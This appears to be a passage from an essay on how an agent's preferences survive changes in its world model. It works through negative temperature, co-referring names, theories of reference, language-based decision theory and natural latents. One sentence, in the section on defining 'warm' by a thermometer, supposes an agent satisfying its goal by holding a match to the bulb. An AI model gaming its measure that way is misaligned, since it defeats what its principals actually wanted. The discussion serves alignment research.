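In the agent's old physics, the temperature of a sample is the average kinetic energy of its particles, up to a constant factor. Rudolf Clausius derived this relation for gases in the nineteenth century. In *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature*, Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021) complain that even good books on the philosophy of science treat it as the general link between mechanics and heat, although it holds only for a special class of systems.

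The more general definition comes from statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of large systems by counting the possible arrangements of their parts. If a system with energy E has W possible arrangements, its entropy is S = k log W, where k is a constant. Its temperature T then follows from

1/T = dS/dE,

the rate at which the entropy rises as the system gains energy. Suppose one body would gain 5 units of entropy from a unit of energy, and another would lose 3 by giving it up. If they touch, energy flows from the second to the first, because the total entropy then rises by 2. So energy flows from the body with the smaller dS/dE, which is the hotter one, until the two rates are equal.

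For a gas of N atoms, W grows roughly as E^(3N/2). The entropy is therefore (3N/2)k log E plus a constant, dS/dE is 3Nk/(2E), and the average energy per atom is (3/2)kT. The two definitions agree here, so an agent that has met only ordinary objects doesn't need to decide which one it means by "temperature".

Purcell and Pound (1951) experimented on a crystal of lithium fluoride for which the definitions of temperature disagree. Its nuclei have a property called spin, which makes them act like small magnets. In a magnetic field, a nucleus has low energy when it points along the field and high energy when it points against it. A spin can therefore hold only a limited amount of energy, whereas a moving atom can always move faster. Suppose there are ten spins with two energy levels each, the gap between the levels is the unit of energy, and k is 1.

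| Spins in the upper level | Possible arrangements | 1/T, counting arrangements at this energy | 1/T, counting arrangements at this energy or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 252 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 210 | −0.37 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 120 | −0.77 | 0.09 |

The third column applies the definition above, estimating dS/dE from the entropies one energy step above and below. Once more than half the spins are in the upper level, adding energy leaves fewer possible arrangements, so the entropy falls and the temperature is negative. The last column uses a rival definition of entropy.

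Pound had found that the spins in very pure lithium fluoride take minutes to reach equilibrium with the lattice, the regular structure in which the atoms sit. The spins interact with one another within about a hundred-thousandth of a second, so for a while they have a temperature of their own. Baldovin and colleagues describe how Purcell and Pound let a crystal reach equilibrium in a strong magnetic field, then reversed the field too quickly for the spins to follow. Each spin kept its direction, but the low-energy direction was now the high-energy one. In the table, the reversal raises the number of spins in the upper level from three to seven and changes 1/T from 0.77 to −0.77. The lattice stayed at room temperature.

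A negative temperature is hotter than any positive one. Energy flows towards the larger 1/T, and every positive number is larger than every negative one, so the spins give up energy to anything with a positive temperature. Baldovin and colleagues think that physicists use T rather than 1/T only for historical reasons.

The agent can now judge the same crystal warm or not warm, depending on how it defines temperature. If temperature is the average energy of motion, the crystal is not warm, because its atoms move no faster than those in any other crystal of its kind at room temperature. If temperature is what satisfies 1/T = dS/dE, the spins are hotter than any stone lying in the sun. Suppose the agent must choose between this crystal and an even chance of getting a warm stone, which is worth 5. It should take the chance of a stone under the first definition and the crystal under the second.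 Even under the second, it might wonder whether hot spins make the whole sample warm.

Physicists disagree about whether the spins can have a negative temperature. Dunkel and Hilbert, in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (2013), blamed negative temperatures on an inconsistent definition of entropy. They preferred a formula usually credited to Josiah Willard Gibbs, which counts the arrangements at or below the system's energy. That number never falls as energy rises, so the temperature is never negative, and they reported that the formula gave reasonable heat capacities in every case they could calculate exactly. Baldovin and colleagues kept the usual definition because two bodies in contact are in equilibrium exactly when their values of dS/dE are equal. Abraham and Penrose, in *Physics of negative absolute temperatures*, found that the Gibbs formula leads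 to predictions that conflict with existing experiments on nuclear spins.

The usual definition seems to have the stronger case, but the agent's preferences would depend on which definition is correct. *On the dispute between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy* (2016) proves that, for very large systems, Gibbs's 1/T is zero wherever the usual 1/T is negative. The spins would then be infinitely hot, so they would still count as warm. But an agent that wanted the warmer of two such spin systems would have a preference under the usual definition and none under Gibbs's. *Negative Absolute Temperatures* (2019) defends a minority view that no physical system can have a negative temperature.

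### Worlds, sentences and roles

The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms constrain how the values of propositions relate to one another. They don't determine whether "this sample is warm" is true of the crystal, which is part of why Kosoy wanted the theory to specify a language. How much the axioms leave out depends on what a proposition is.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, among other philosophers, identified a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "This sample is warm" is then a set of worlds, and either the worlds where the sample is a crystal like Purcell and Pound's belong to it or they don't. On this view, learning physics helps the agent tell more worlds apart but never changes the propositions. But possible worlds are complete descriptions of how things might be, and the set of them is fixed from the start. Moving to propositions was supposed to make such a fixed space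 unnecessary. The view also leaves the agent's difficulty unresolved. The agent's old beliefs and preferences fit a set that includes the crystal just as well as one that excludes it, so we need some further account of which set it had in mind.

Suppose instead that propositions are sentences, as they are in logical induction and in some decision theories built on a formal language. "This sample is warm" is a sentence in both the old theory and the new one, so it can keep its value of 10 with no translation. But the agent still needs rules for applying it. Suppose its old theory included these two:

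- A thing is warm exactly if its particles move at least as energetically as those of a similar thing at 40 °C.
- A thing that gives energy to a body at 40 °C is itself warm.

The agent then learns that the spins of the crystal's nuclei would give energy to a body at 40 °C, although the nuclei move no faster than they normally do at room temperature. Its theory now implies both that the nuclei are warm and that they aren't. To remove the contradiction, it must give up or restrict one of the rules, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Someone has to interpret the sentence, and the value attached to it doesn't help them do so.

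A proposition could also be a role in the agent's inferences and observations. This seems closer to how people understand scientific words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) traces the idea to the physicist Pierre Duhem and finds its most explicit statement in Paul Feyerabend, who held that a term's meaning depends on how it is built into a theory. But if every inference is part of the role, any change in the theory of heat gives "warm" a new meaning. The agent has no old preference about warmth in the new sense, so each discovery would be a complete ontological crisis.

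We could avoid this by counting only the inferences that define the term. But Papineau (1996) noted that the arguments of the philosopher W. V. Quine suggest we cannot separate a theory's defining assumptions from its ordinary claims, and that nothing obvious in scientific or everyday thinking supports such a distinction. The rule about moving particles might be part of what "warm" meant, or just something the agent believed about warm things.

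De Blanc's φ can be seen as a role theory that replaces this distinction with a score. The score did not determine which old cell matched the middle of the corridor, because two fitted equally well. Deciding when two roles are similar enough to count as the same is the ontology identification problem.

### One writer under two names

In the crystal example, one word might stand for two quantities. Philosophers of language have worked for much longer on the reverse case, in which two names stand for one thing. Mahtani's *Precis of The Objects of Credence* (2024) summarises her book on what that case means for credences, or degrees of belief. Her main example is Tom, who doesn't know that George Orwell was Eric Blair's pen name. He is confident that Orwell is a writer but doubts that Blair is.

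Orwell is Blair, so on the usual account of possible worlds, every world in which Orwell is a writer is a world in which Blair is a writer. The two propositions are the same set of worlds, so Tom can't have different credences in them. But he does, and he would bet accordingly. Mahtani concludes that credences are about a person under a particular name or description, not about the person as such. In her book *The objects of credence*, she makes the same point with Hesperus (the evening star) and Phosphorus (the morning star), which are both Venus.

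The same puzzle arises for desirabilities. Suppose Tom gives "I have lunch with George Orwell" a desirability of 10 and "I have lunch with Eric Blair", whom he knows as a dull neighbour, a desirability of 2. If these are one proposition, the Jeffrey–Bolker theory allows it only one value and can't represent Tom's preferences. If they are two, they become one when he learns the truth, and he can keep at most one of the numbers. If he had already considered that they might be the same person, he could have ranked "I have lunch with Orwell, who is Blair", and that value would carry over. Otherwise his old preferences don't determine the new value. He'll probably be glad to have lunch with Orwell, though perhaps less glad than he would have been before.

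Learning what temperature is can be like this too. If temperature is by its nature the quantity that satisfies 1/T = dS/dE, and a warm sample is one at 313 K or above, then the proposition that a sample is warm and the proposition that its dS/dE is at most 1/313 are the same set of possible worlds. A student who was sure of one could not then doubt the other, but physics students often have such doubts.

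Mahtani considers two kinds of solution and finds difficulties with every version of both. The first keeps ordinary possible worlds and tries to explain Tom's attitudes with a theory of names or of belief reports. Bertrand Russell, for example, treated names as disguised descriptions, so Tom's belief would be about whoever wrote *Animal Farm*. The second changes what counts as a state, for instance by admitting impossible worlds in which Orwell is not Blair.

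Chalmers (2011), in *Frege's puzzle and the objects of credence*, proposed that credences attach to sets of epistemically possible scenarios, which are roughly the ways the world might be that reasoning alone can't rule out. They include a scenario in which Orwell and Blair are different people, and presumably others in which temperature just is average energy of motion. This works well for Tom, but the scenarios again form a fixed space, larger than the space of worlds. The agent in the old physics had never considered scenarios with hot spins, and we would still need to know whether its word "warm" applied in them.

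### How a word keeps its reference

All of these accounts require us to specify which quantity the agent's old word referred to. Philosophers of science faced a similar question about scientific terms when they tried to explain how physicists who disagree about heat can still be talking about the same thing.

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, developed an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A theory can be written as one long sentence, with a variable in place of each term the theory introduces, so that it claims only that there are things that stand in the described relations. Ramsey had observed that this sentence, called the theory's Ramsey sentence, has exactly the same consequences as the original theory for statements in the older vocabulary. Rudolf Carnap added a second sentence, which gives the new terms their meaning by stipulating that if anything fits the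 description, the terms name things that do. Lewis required that the description be fitted uniquely, so the terms name nothing if several things fit it or if nothing does, as with "phlogiston".

On this account, we don't choose what temperature is. The old theory of heat supplies a description, and the new physics reveals what fits it. Suppose the old description was this:

1. Energy flows from bodies with more of it to bodies with less.
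2. Bodies left in contact end up with the same amount.
3. It is proportional to the average energy of moving particles.

No quantity does all of this for the crystal, so strictly "temperature" names nothing, and even a stove is not warm. Lewis foresaw this kind of problem and suggested that a term might name whatever comes near enough to fitting, and that we could treat a slightly weaker theory as the one that really introduced the term. If we drop the third clause, the quantity in 1/T = dS/dE fits, provided we read "more" as "smaller 1/T", and the crystal's spins are hot. If we keep the third clause and restrict the first two to ordinary bodies, the average energy of motion fits, and the crystal is not warm. If we weaken the theory until both quantities fit, the description no longer picks out just one, so by Lewis's rule "temperature" again names nothing.

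Physicists had good reason to drop the third clause, because they wanted a quantity that predicts where energy will go in every system. Lewis thought it reasonable to hope that a good scientific theory has only one realization. There is less reason to hope that an agent's goals have only one, because nobody tests goals against experiments.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that reference depends much less on what speakers believe. People apply a word such as "water" to samples around them, and it refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as those samples, even if everyone's theory about that nature is false. Later speakers inherit the reference by learning the word from earlier ones. This explains how someone who believed heat was a fluid could still talk about the warmth of a fire. Lewis's approach can include something similar, because a description may mention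 causes. According to *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*, a blog post on his views, the description that goes with "Aristotle" could be "the person at the origin of our use of the name".

The causal theory does worse with the crystal than with water. People presumably learned to say "warm" from fires, sunlit stones and living bodies, all of which had energetic particles and a small 1/T. Because the two features always occurred together, tracing the word back to its first uses doesn't show which one it refers to. A physicist might argue that 1/T is the underlying nature, since it explains the flow of energy in every kind of system. But fast molecules hitting the skin also explain why a fire feels warm.

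The agent could avoid theories altogether by defining "warm" to mean that a certain thermometer reads at least 40 °C when it touches the sample. A thermometer held against the crystal shows room temperature, so by this definition the crystal is not warm. No ordinary thermometer could show a negative absolute temperature because, as Baldovin and colleagues explain, if a system at negative temperature reaches equilibrium with one that can have only positive temperatures, their shared temperature must be positive. An experimenter who instead measured the magnetization of the nuclei would find that it pointed against the field and would calculate a negative temperature.

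So the agent needs some theory to say which instruments count as thermometers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtually every method of measuring temperature relies on laws of thermodynamics. A gas thermometer, for example, relies on the ideal gas law, which implies that the pressure of a gas in a rigid container is proportional to its temperature. Real gases depart from this law when they are cold and dense, and people then correct the reading, so the reading can't be what they mean by "temperature".

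Anchoring gives the agent a definite value for any sample it can test with the thermometer. But it has the same drawback as defining utility on the agent's percepts, because an agent that only wants the thermometer to read 40 °C can hold a match to the bulb.

### A cost that every theory bears

Defenders of the Jeffrey–Bolker theory can reply that these problems are not specific to theories that attach value to propositions. Any theory that ascribes beliefs to an agent has to connect them to the world. Savage's cook has a state called "the sixth egg is rotten", and someone must explain what makes an egg count as rotten, so Savage's theory needs a semantics too. The problem of two names also affects both theories, since Mahtani argues that the states, outcomes and actions in a decision table all depend on how we describe them.

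This reply is right, so the crystal is no reason to go back to utility functions on states. A utility function on temperatures fails here for the same reason, since its builder has to say which quantity goes in. But the claim was that ontological crises disappear if preferences attach to propositions, and the fact that both approaches share this difficulty counts against that claim.

The agent's beliefs also depend less on the answer than its preferences do. Once the agent knows how fast the atoms move, how the spins are arranged and which way energy will flow, it can predict everything the crystal will do without deciding whether the crystal counts as warm. For prediction, it can replace the word with two new ones. But its preference assigned 10 to being warm, so it still has to decide which of the new words the 10 applies to.

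Even a perfect theory of reference might not settle what the agent should value. Suppose philosophers proved that "warm" had always meant having a 1/T of at most 1/313, and that hot spins are enough to make a sample warm. The agent's value of 10 for warm samples would then be an average over every kind of warm sample. As with the rare isotope in diamonds, that average doesn't settle the value of a sample that is warm only in its spins. If the agent wanted warm samples to heat cold hands, it should give the crystal 0, because nuclear spins hold far too little energy for a hand to feel. It would have the same reason to choose the stone if philosophers had proved the opposite.

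## An instruction that does not settle every detail

The agent that valued warm samples started with the word "warm" and then had to work out what it applied to. Some economists and computer scientists build decision theory in the same order, starting from the descriptions an agent uses when it chooses and deriving the states of the world from its preferences. If ontological crises arose only because the states were fixed in advance, such a theory should avoid them.

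### Choices as small programs

People usually choose between options such as buying 100 shares of IBM and leaving the money in the bank, rather than between functions from states to consequences. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, therefore treat an act as a short program. The agent builds it from basic choices, such as "buy 100 shares of Google", and yes-or-no tests about the world, joined by "if", "then" and "otherwise". An example is "if my broker recommends IBM, then buy IBM, otherwise buy Google".

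The agent ranks these programs, and the main condition on the ranking is cancellation. Suppose an investor can buy some shares or keep the money, and can test whether the shares' price is high or low compared with the company's earnings. Consider two pairs of programs:

- "buy" and "keep the money"
- "buy only if the price is low" and "buy only if the price is high"

One pair of programs is "buy" and "keep the money", and the other is "buy only if the price is low" and "buy only if the price is high". Whatever the price, exactly one program in each pair buys, so neither pair can be better overall. If the investor thinks "buy only if the price is low" is at least as good as "buy", cancellation requires them to think "keep the money" is at least as good as "buy only if the price is high".

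Blume and colleagues proved that a complete ranking of programs satisfies cancellation exactly when we can construct states, outcomes, a probability and a utility function for which the agent ranks programs by expected utility. Savage needed states and consequences before he could describe an act, but Blume and colleagues construct them in their proof. Each state can be a complete list of answers to the agent's tests.

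However, these probabilities and utilities are much less definite than Savage's. Suppose the investor ranks "buy" first, then "buy only if the price is low", then "buy only if the price is high", and "keep the money" last. Any probability above one half for a low price fits this ranking, along with any utilities that put buying above keeping. The ranking of Savage's agent determines exact probabilities because it covers infinitely many acts, whereas this investor ranks only four. Blume and colleagues also caution that it makes sense to speak of beliefs and desires here only if there is an independent reason to choose a particular set of outcomes.

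Two people with the same preferences can have different languages. Suppose both prefer $50,000 to 100 shares of Google, and the shares to nothing. Each basic choice must have one definite outcome in each state, so with only one state the shares would be worth exactly $50,000 or exactly nothing. Two equally likely states are enough if the shares bring $50,000 in one and nothing in the other. One person has no words for these states. The other has the test "Google is a good investment" in their language, and values the shares like $50,000 if it is true and like nothing if it is false. The same probabilities and utilities represent both people's preferences, but only the second person can wonder whether Google is a good investment.

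An investor who studies price/earnings ratios can trade with an astrologer who has never heard of them and consults the position of the moon. They only need to be able to buy and sell the same shares.

A person may also fail to notice that two descriptions are equivalent. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When they read how many patients survive each treatment, 18 per cent preferred radiation, but 44 per cent did when they read the same figures as deaths. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews many other experiments in which wording changes choices.

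Blume and colleagues represent this by giving each agent a "theory", the set of statements it takes for granted. If the theory doesn't include the equivalence of "90 out of 100 live" and "10 out of 100 die", the agent may rank the treatments differently under the two descriptions. Once the agent adds the equivalence, cancellation requires it to give up at least one of those preferences. Tom likewise had to give up at least one of his two values for lunch when he learned that Orwell was Blair.

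### The astrologer learns about price/earnings ratios

In this framework, an agent can learn the answer to a test or settle a comparison between two programs that it had left open. Blume and colleagues treat both as conditionalisation. This works for comparisons because they allow incomplete rankings, so a state can include one of the complete rankings the agent might come to adopt. They left learning about new tests for later work.

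Their conditions still show how much an agent would have to add. Suppose the astrologer prefers buying the shares to keeping the money, and then learns what a price/earnings ratio is. If we ignore his astrological tests, he now has four programs instead of two. Seven complete rankings of them satisfy cancellation and agree with his old preference. Three contain ties, and these are the other four:

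| Best | Next | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Buy only if low | Buy only if high | Keep the money |
| Buy | Buy only if high | Buy only if low | Keep the money |
| Buy only if low | Buy | Keep the money | Buy only if high |
| Buy only if high | Buy | Keep the money | Buy only if low |

If he can't look up the ratio, his old preference still implies that he should buy. If he can, it doesn't determine whether he should buy at a high ratio, a low one, or both. He could settle this with one more comparison, which he has to supply himself. If he decides that buying only at a low ratio is better than buying regardless, that rules out the other rankings in the table and the three with ties. The theory describes him accurately while he is undecided, unlike Bolker's axioms, which require a complete ranking.

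### Making a sentence true

Blume and colleagues take the basic choices as given, with no internal structure. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) describe these choices in the same language as the tests. Their basic acts have the form do(X), where X is a sentence the agent somehow makes true. One example is raising the minimum wage to $15. This description leaves open whether businesses close or jobs disappear, so people who agree on the policy can expect different results from it.

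A selection function supplies the missing details. Given the current state and a sentence, it picks one state in which the sentence is true. Stalnaker introduced the idea to explain counterfactuals. On his account, "If she had missed the train, she would have been late" is true if she is late in the closest possible world in which she misses the train. In Bjorndahl and Halpern's theory, the closest state depends on the agent's view of the world, which we can often infer from the agent's preferences.

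Suppose a household robot's language has two propositions, "the wall is painted" and "the ladder is put away". This gives four states, and in the current one the wall is unpainted and the ladder is put away. The instruction do(painted) is compatible with two states, because the ladder may end up put away or left out. A painted wall has utility 10 if the ladder is put away and 7 if it isn't. A tidy robot is indifferent between do(painted) and do(painted and ladder put away), while an untidy robot is indifferent between do(painted) and do(painted and ladder left out). These indifferences reveal their selection functions. Even if the robots agree on every probability and utility, the tidy one values the instruction at 10 and the untidy one values it at 7.

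Bjorndahl and Halpern proved that if an agent has a complete ranking of such acts, and of the programs built from them, four conditions guarantee an expected-utility representation with a selection function:

- The ranking satisfies cancellation.
- Making a sentence true when it is already true is as good as doing nothing.
- Given a full description of the current state, the agent values a vague instruction exactly as it values one of its more precise versions, or any instruction in between.
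- Closeness is transitive, so if A is at least as close as B, and B is at least as close as C, then A is at least as close as C.

The agent must also rank some very specific acts, including one for every complete description of the world and one for every pair of such descriptions joined by "or".

The third condition departs from the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. In that theory, "the wall is painted" has a desirability of 8.5 if the ladder is equally likely to end up put away or left out. By contrast, do(painted) is worth either 10 or 7 to a robot that knows the current state. It can have a value in between only if the robot is unsure of the current state.

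*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the theory to plans with several steps, such as walking to a café and, if it is open, calling a friend. It obtains the representation from a version of cancellation alone. This puts so few conditions on the selection function that one step can undo an earlier one. After do(painted), the instruction do(ladder put away) takes the robot to whichever state with the ladder put away it considers closest, and nothing guarantees that the wall is still painted there.

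### Lead in the paint

Suppose the robot learns that paint can contain lead, and adds the proposition "the paint contains lead" to its language. There are now eight states, four of which are compatible with do(painted). The language still contains every old instruction, so the robot can go on preferring do(painted) to doing nothing.

But the old selection function doesn't cover the new states. Four of them have an unpainted wall, and in each of these the robot must choose between leaded and unleaded paint. Even if it changes nothing when the wall is already painted and treats the ladder as before, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to extend the selection function for this one instruction.

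The robot might, for example, use the tin in the shed, whatever it contains. It might instead always find lead-free paint, or always find leaded paint, perhaps because leaded paint lasts longer. Suppose the tin has a 20 per cent chance of containing lead, and that the robot puts the ladder away, as before. Let x be the utility of a wall with lead-free paint and y the utility of a wall with leaded paint.

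| How the robot carries out do(painted) | Value if x = 12 and y = 2 | What keeps the value at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the tin in the shed | 10 | 0.8x + 0.2y = 10 |
| Always finds lead-free paint | 12 | x = 10 |
| Always finds leaded paint | 2 | y = 10 |

The robots have the same beliefs about the tin and the same utilities, but they assign the instruction three different values. If leaving the wall alone is worth 6, the robot that always finds leaded paint should do that.

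The equation for the tin has the same form as the one for isotopes in diamonds and has just as many solutions. The rule x = 10 constrains even less, because it places no limit on the value of a wall with leaded paint. The robot therefore has to settle both what the instruction will lead to and how good that result is, and its old preferences determine neither.

The robot has ranked the old instructions but not yet new ones such as do(painted without lead), and Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem doesn't apply until it has ranked those too. Whether it extends its ranking faithfully depends on why someone asked for a painted wall. If she wanted a room where her children could play safely, the robot that insists on lead-free paint has understood her, but before the discovery its preferences were the same as the other two robots'.

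Bjorndahl and Halpern don't consider a language that grows. They suggest extending the theory to infinitely many propositions, to several agents, and to plans such as "do this until that happens", but in each case the agent would still have all its propositions from the start.

*Subjective Causality* replaces the selection function with a causal model. The agent's preferences determine the model's equations uniquely only under a strict condition. In every situation the agent considers possible, and after any intervention, each remaining variable must have exactly one value that the agent could also set without making the result better or worse. A robot that is indifferent between putting the ladder away and leaving it out violates this condition, so its preferences don't determine what it expects to happen to the ladder. If it later learns that a ladder left out would block a fire exit, the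 value of do(painted) will depend on that expectation.

### Translating the old language into the new one

Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2025), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, study agents who use different languages, including the same agent at different times. In one example, one trader describes the price of oil in steps of $10 and another in steps of 100 yuan, each worth $15. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between $75 and $105, which the dollar trader can't express exactly. The inner translation is the most general sentence in the dollar trader's language that implies the original, "between $80 and $100". The outer translation is the most specific one that the original implies, "between $70 and $110". If the yuan trader allows for negative prices and the dollar trader thinks they are impossible, "below 200 yuan" has no outer translation, because nothing the dollar trader can say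 covers a negative price.

The robot's old sentences translate exactly, since "the wall is painted" covers the same cases as "the wall is painted, with or without lead". The new sentence "the wall is painted and the paint contains lead" has the outer translation "the wall is painted", and its inner translation is a contradiction. These translations limit its probability to between zero and the probability that the wall is painted, but they don't limit its desirability, because a more specific proposition can be far better or far worse, even though it can't be more probable.

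Guerdjikova and colleagues list three consistency conditions for translations. They prove that a translation satisfies these conditions exactly when both languages describe parts of a single set of states, provided the languages meet a technical requirement that every finite language meets. So starting from language doesn't eliminate states, because once the robot can translate its old words into its new ones, there is a set of states that both languages describe. But the robot can construct this set only after it has learned the new words, so it couldn't have defined its utility function on the set beforehand.

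The conditions also don't determine which translation is correct. The robot could translate "painted" as "not painted" and "not painted" as "painted" and still satisfy all three, because they concern only the logical relations between sentences. De Blanc's corridor had the same ambiguity between left and right, which the agent could resolve by looking for the ends. The robot can rule out the reversed translation by looking at the wall, but it can't learn how much a wall with leaded paint is worth that way.

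## A coin described by two different models

The robot in the last example could translate "painted" as "not painted" because the translation rules concerned only the logic of its two languages. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory has no rules for matching old propositions with new ones. But two models of the same world usually share predictions as well as logic, and recent work examines when shared predictions are enough to force a match.

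Suppose a collector gives a coin that favours heads a desirability of 10 and any other coin 0. In her model, each coin has a fixed bias, the probability that it lands heads, and before flipping a coin she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She then adopts a model without biases, in which each coin behaves like an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Each flip draws a ball at random and returns it along with another ball of the same kind.

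The two models give every sequence of flips the same probability. Two heads in a row, for example, have a probability of 1/3 in both, which is 1/2 × 2/3 in the urn model and the average of b² over every bias b in the bias model. The collector could not learn which model is right from any number of flips, but her preference was about biases, and the urn model has none. De Blanc's program would search for the map that fits the two models best. The collector would be better off with a guarantee, before she saw the urn model, that it would contain a counterpart of what she cared about.

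### Hidden variables that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when such a guarantee is possible. They divide the data into parts and look at each model's latent, or hidden, variables. A latent variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know the variable, one part of the data gives us no further information about another.
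- *Redundancy*: we can work out the variable from any one part alone.

For example, every chunk of a gas in equilibrium has the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring one chunk. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing from the exact motion of the atoms in one chunk about the atoms in a distant one.

Suppose the collector flips a coin 2,000 times and divides the flips into two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias mediates between the batches, because the flips are independent once we know it. The bias is also nearly redundant, because either batch alone gives a close estimate of it. For a coin that is close to fair, the share of heads in 1,000 flips typically differs from the bias by about 0.016 (one standard error). If 620 of the first 1,000 flips land heads, the second batch will almost certainly contain between 550 and 690 heads.

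In the urn model, the first 1,000 flips can affect later flips only by changing what is in the urn. After 620 heads in those flips, the urn holds 621 heads balls and 381 tails balls.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that a variable that mediates between the parts determines every variable we can recover from each part alone. Anything both batches reveal is information they share, and all the information they share passes through the mediator. So the urn's contents must reveal anything about the coin that we can learn from each batch alone.

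The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits of entropy. Entropy is zero for something we know and one bit for the result of a fair coin flip. If the mediation error is at most ε₁ and the redundancy error at most ε₂, the mediator leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell calculated this bound for the question of whether at least half of the first batch landed heads. The first batch determines the answer, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, so the bound is about 0.12 bits. Counting the error for each batch separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. The other rows of this table use the same probabilities.

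| Fact about the first batch | Entropy (bits) | Entropy left after seeing the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Whether at least half the flips landed heads | 1 | 0.058 |
| Which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 the share of heads falls in | 3.32 | about 0.44 |
| The exact number of heads | 9.97 | about 6.1 |
| The result of flip 37 | 1 | 0.72 |

The last column also gives the most uncertainty that any exact mediator can leave. So every model that explains the connection between the batches contains a close counterpart of "this coin favours heads". In the urn model, the counterpart is "the urn holds at least as many heads balls as tails balls", and the collector can give it her old value of 10. Her values are then defined and determined, and they are faithful because the two propositions are true of the same coins, except for a few that are almost fair.

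The second batch helps us guess flip 37 only by showing which way the coin leans, and knowing the exact bias would leave us just as uncertain about that flip. The collector can still look up the result in her records, but if one model had a hidden variable that stored it, she couldn't expect another model to have one too.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved a converse. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to the observable data, and each has a latent variable that mediates between the same two parts of the data. Then the user of one model can be sure that her variable is a function of the other model's variable, whatever that is, only if hers is natural. The other model might use the first part itself as its mediator, or the second, so her variable must be recoverable from either part alone. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that the theorem must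 also assume her own variable mediates, because otherwise she could use a constant, which is a function of everything but carries no information.

Not all data contain a natural latent. With one flip in each batch, the results are correlated, but neither flip determines anything about the other, so no variable meets both conditions exactly. Even a batch of 1,000 flips doesn't determine the exact bias, so we have to round it. Coarser rounding makes the bias easier to recover but leaves more of the correlation between the batches unexplained. An earlier version of the theory allowed "stochastic" latents, which need not be exact functions of the data, but its guarantees were weaker. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does one that the data determine. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem is still open.

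### Condensation

Most data depend on many hidden variables, each relevant to a different part. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers this case. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with an information desk where a clerk looks up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags listing the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a tag for any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

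In an example from *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner 2026), a fair coin selects a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from that topic's two words, "cat" and "dog" for animals or "hammer" and "saw" for tools. This table gives the number of bits the clerk fetches.

| Visitor asks about | Least possible | One notebook per word, no topic notebook | Topic notebook tagged with all three words | Topic notebook tagged with words 2 and 3 only |
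|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Tagging the topic notebook with all three words achieves the minimum for every question, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. A commenter on Demski's post worried that the best arrangement might be one notebook per question, which would be a poor model of concepts. Demski replied that it usually isn't. The table shows why, since without a topic notebook the clerk fetches the topic again for every word.

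Gillen and Chiang (2026) reported Eisenstat's main results in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*. In a perfect condensation, each hidden variable can be recovered from any single item it concerns, as the word "cat" alone reveals the topic. Any two perfect condensations of the same data then agree in the sense that each variable matches its counterpart once we combine it with every variable that concerns the same items and more.

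For instance, one model might record a 0 for "cat" and "hammer" and a 1 for "dog" and "saw", while another records a 0 for "cat" and "saw" and a 1 for "dog" and "hammer". We can't infer what one model recorded from a 0 in the other unless we also know the topic. An agent that wanted word 2 to be "cat" or "hammer" would need two of the other model's variables to express its goal.

Gillen and Chiang showed that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which a single variable concerns all the data. Condensation adds variables of narrower scope, with a weaker guarantee for each. Flip 37 can be recorded in a notebook tagged with that flip alone. Demski emphasised that the hidden variables may belong to a larger space than the questions, so a new concept need not be definable from old ones. This is an advantage over Bolker's theorem, which covers only one algebra.

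Individual coin flips don't allow perfect condensation, because one flip doesn't reveal the bias. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, therefore proposed a weaker condition, almost perfect condensation, which requires only that a large enough number of the relevant items reveal the variable. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that a model meets this condition if its score is low enough, meaning that its clerks fetch little more than the minimum. Two such models have variables that match one to one if the variables also concern sufficiently different sets of items. Otherwise, a small group of variables in one model determines each variable in the other.

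Eisenstat's example of an imperfect match is a random walk, in which a number rises or falls by 1 at every step. One model might store its value at step 500, and another its values at steps 400 and 600. Given any stored value, the earlier values are independent of the later ones, but the choice of which steps to store is arbitrary. From the values at steps 400 and 600, we can estimate the value at step 500 to within about 7, compared with about 22 if we knew neither. An agent that had defined its goal using the first model's variable would find no single counterpart in the second. Eisenstat also mentioned models from statistical physics for which nobody yet knows what the theorem implies.

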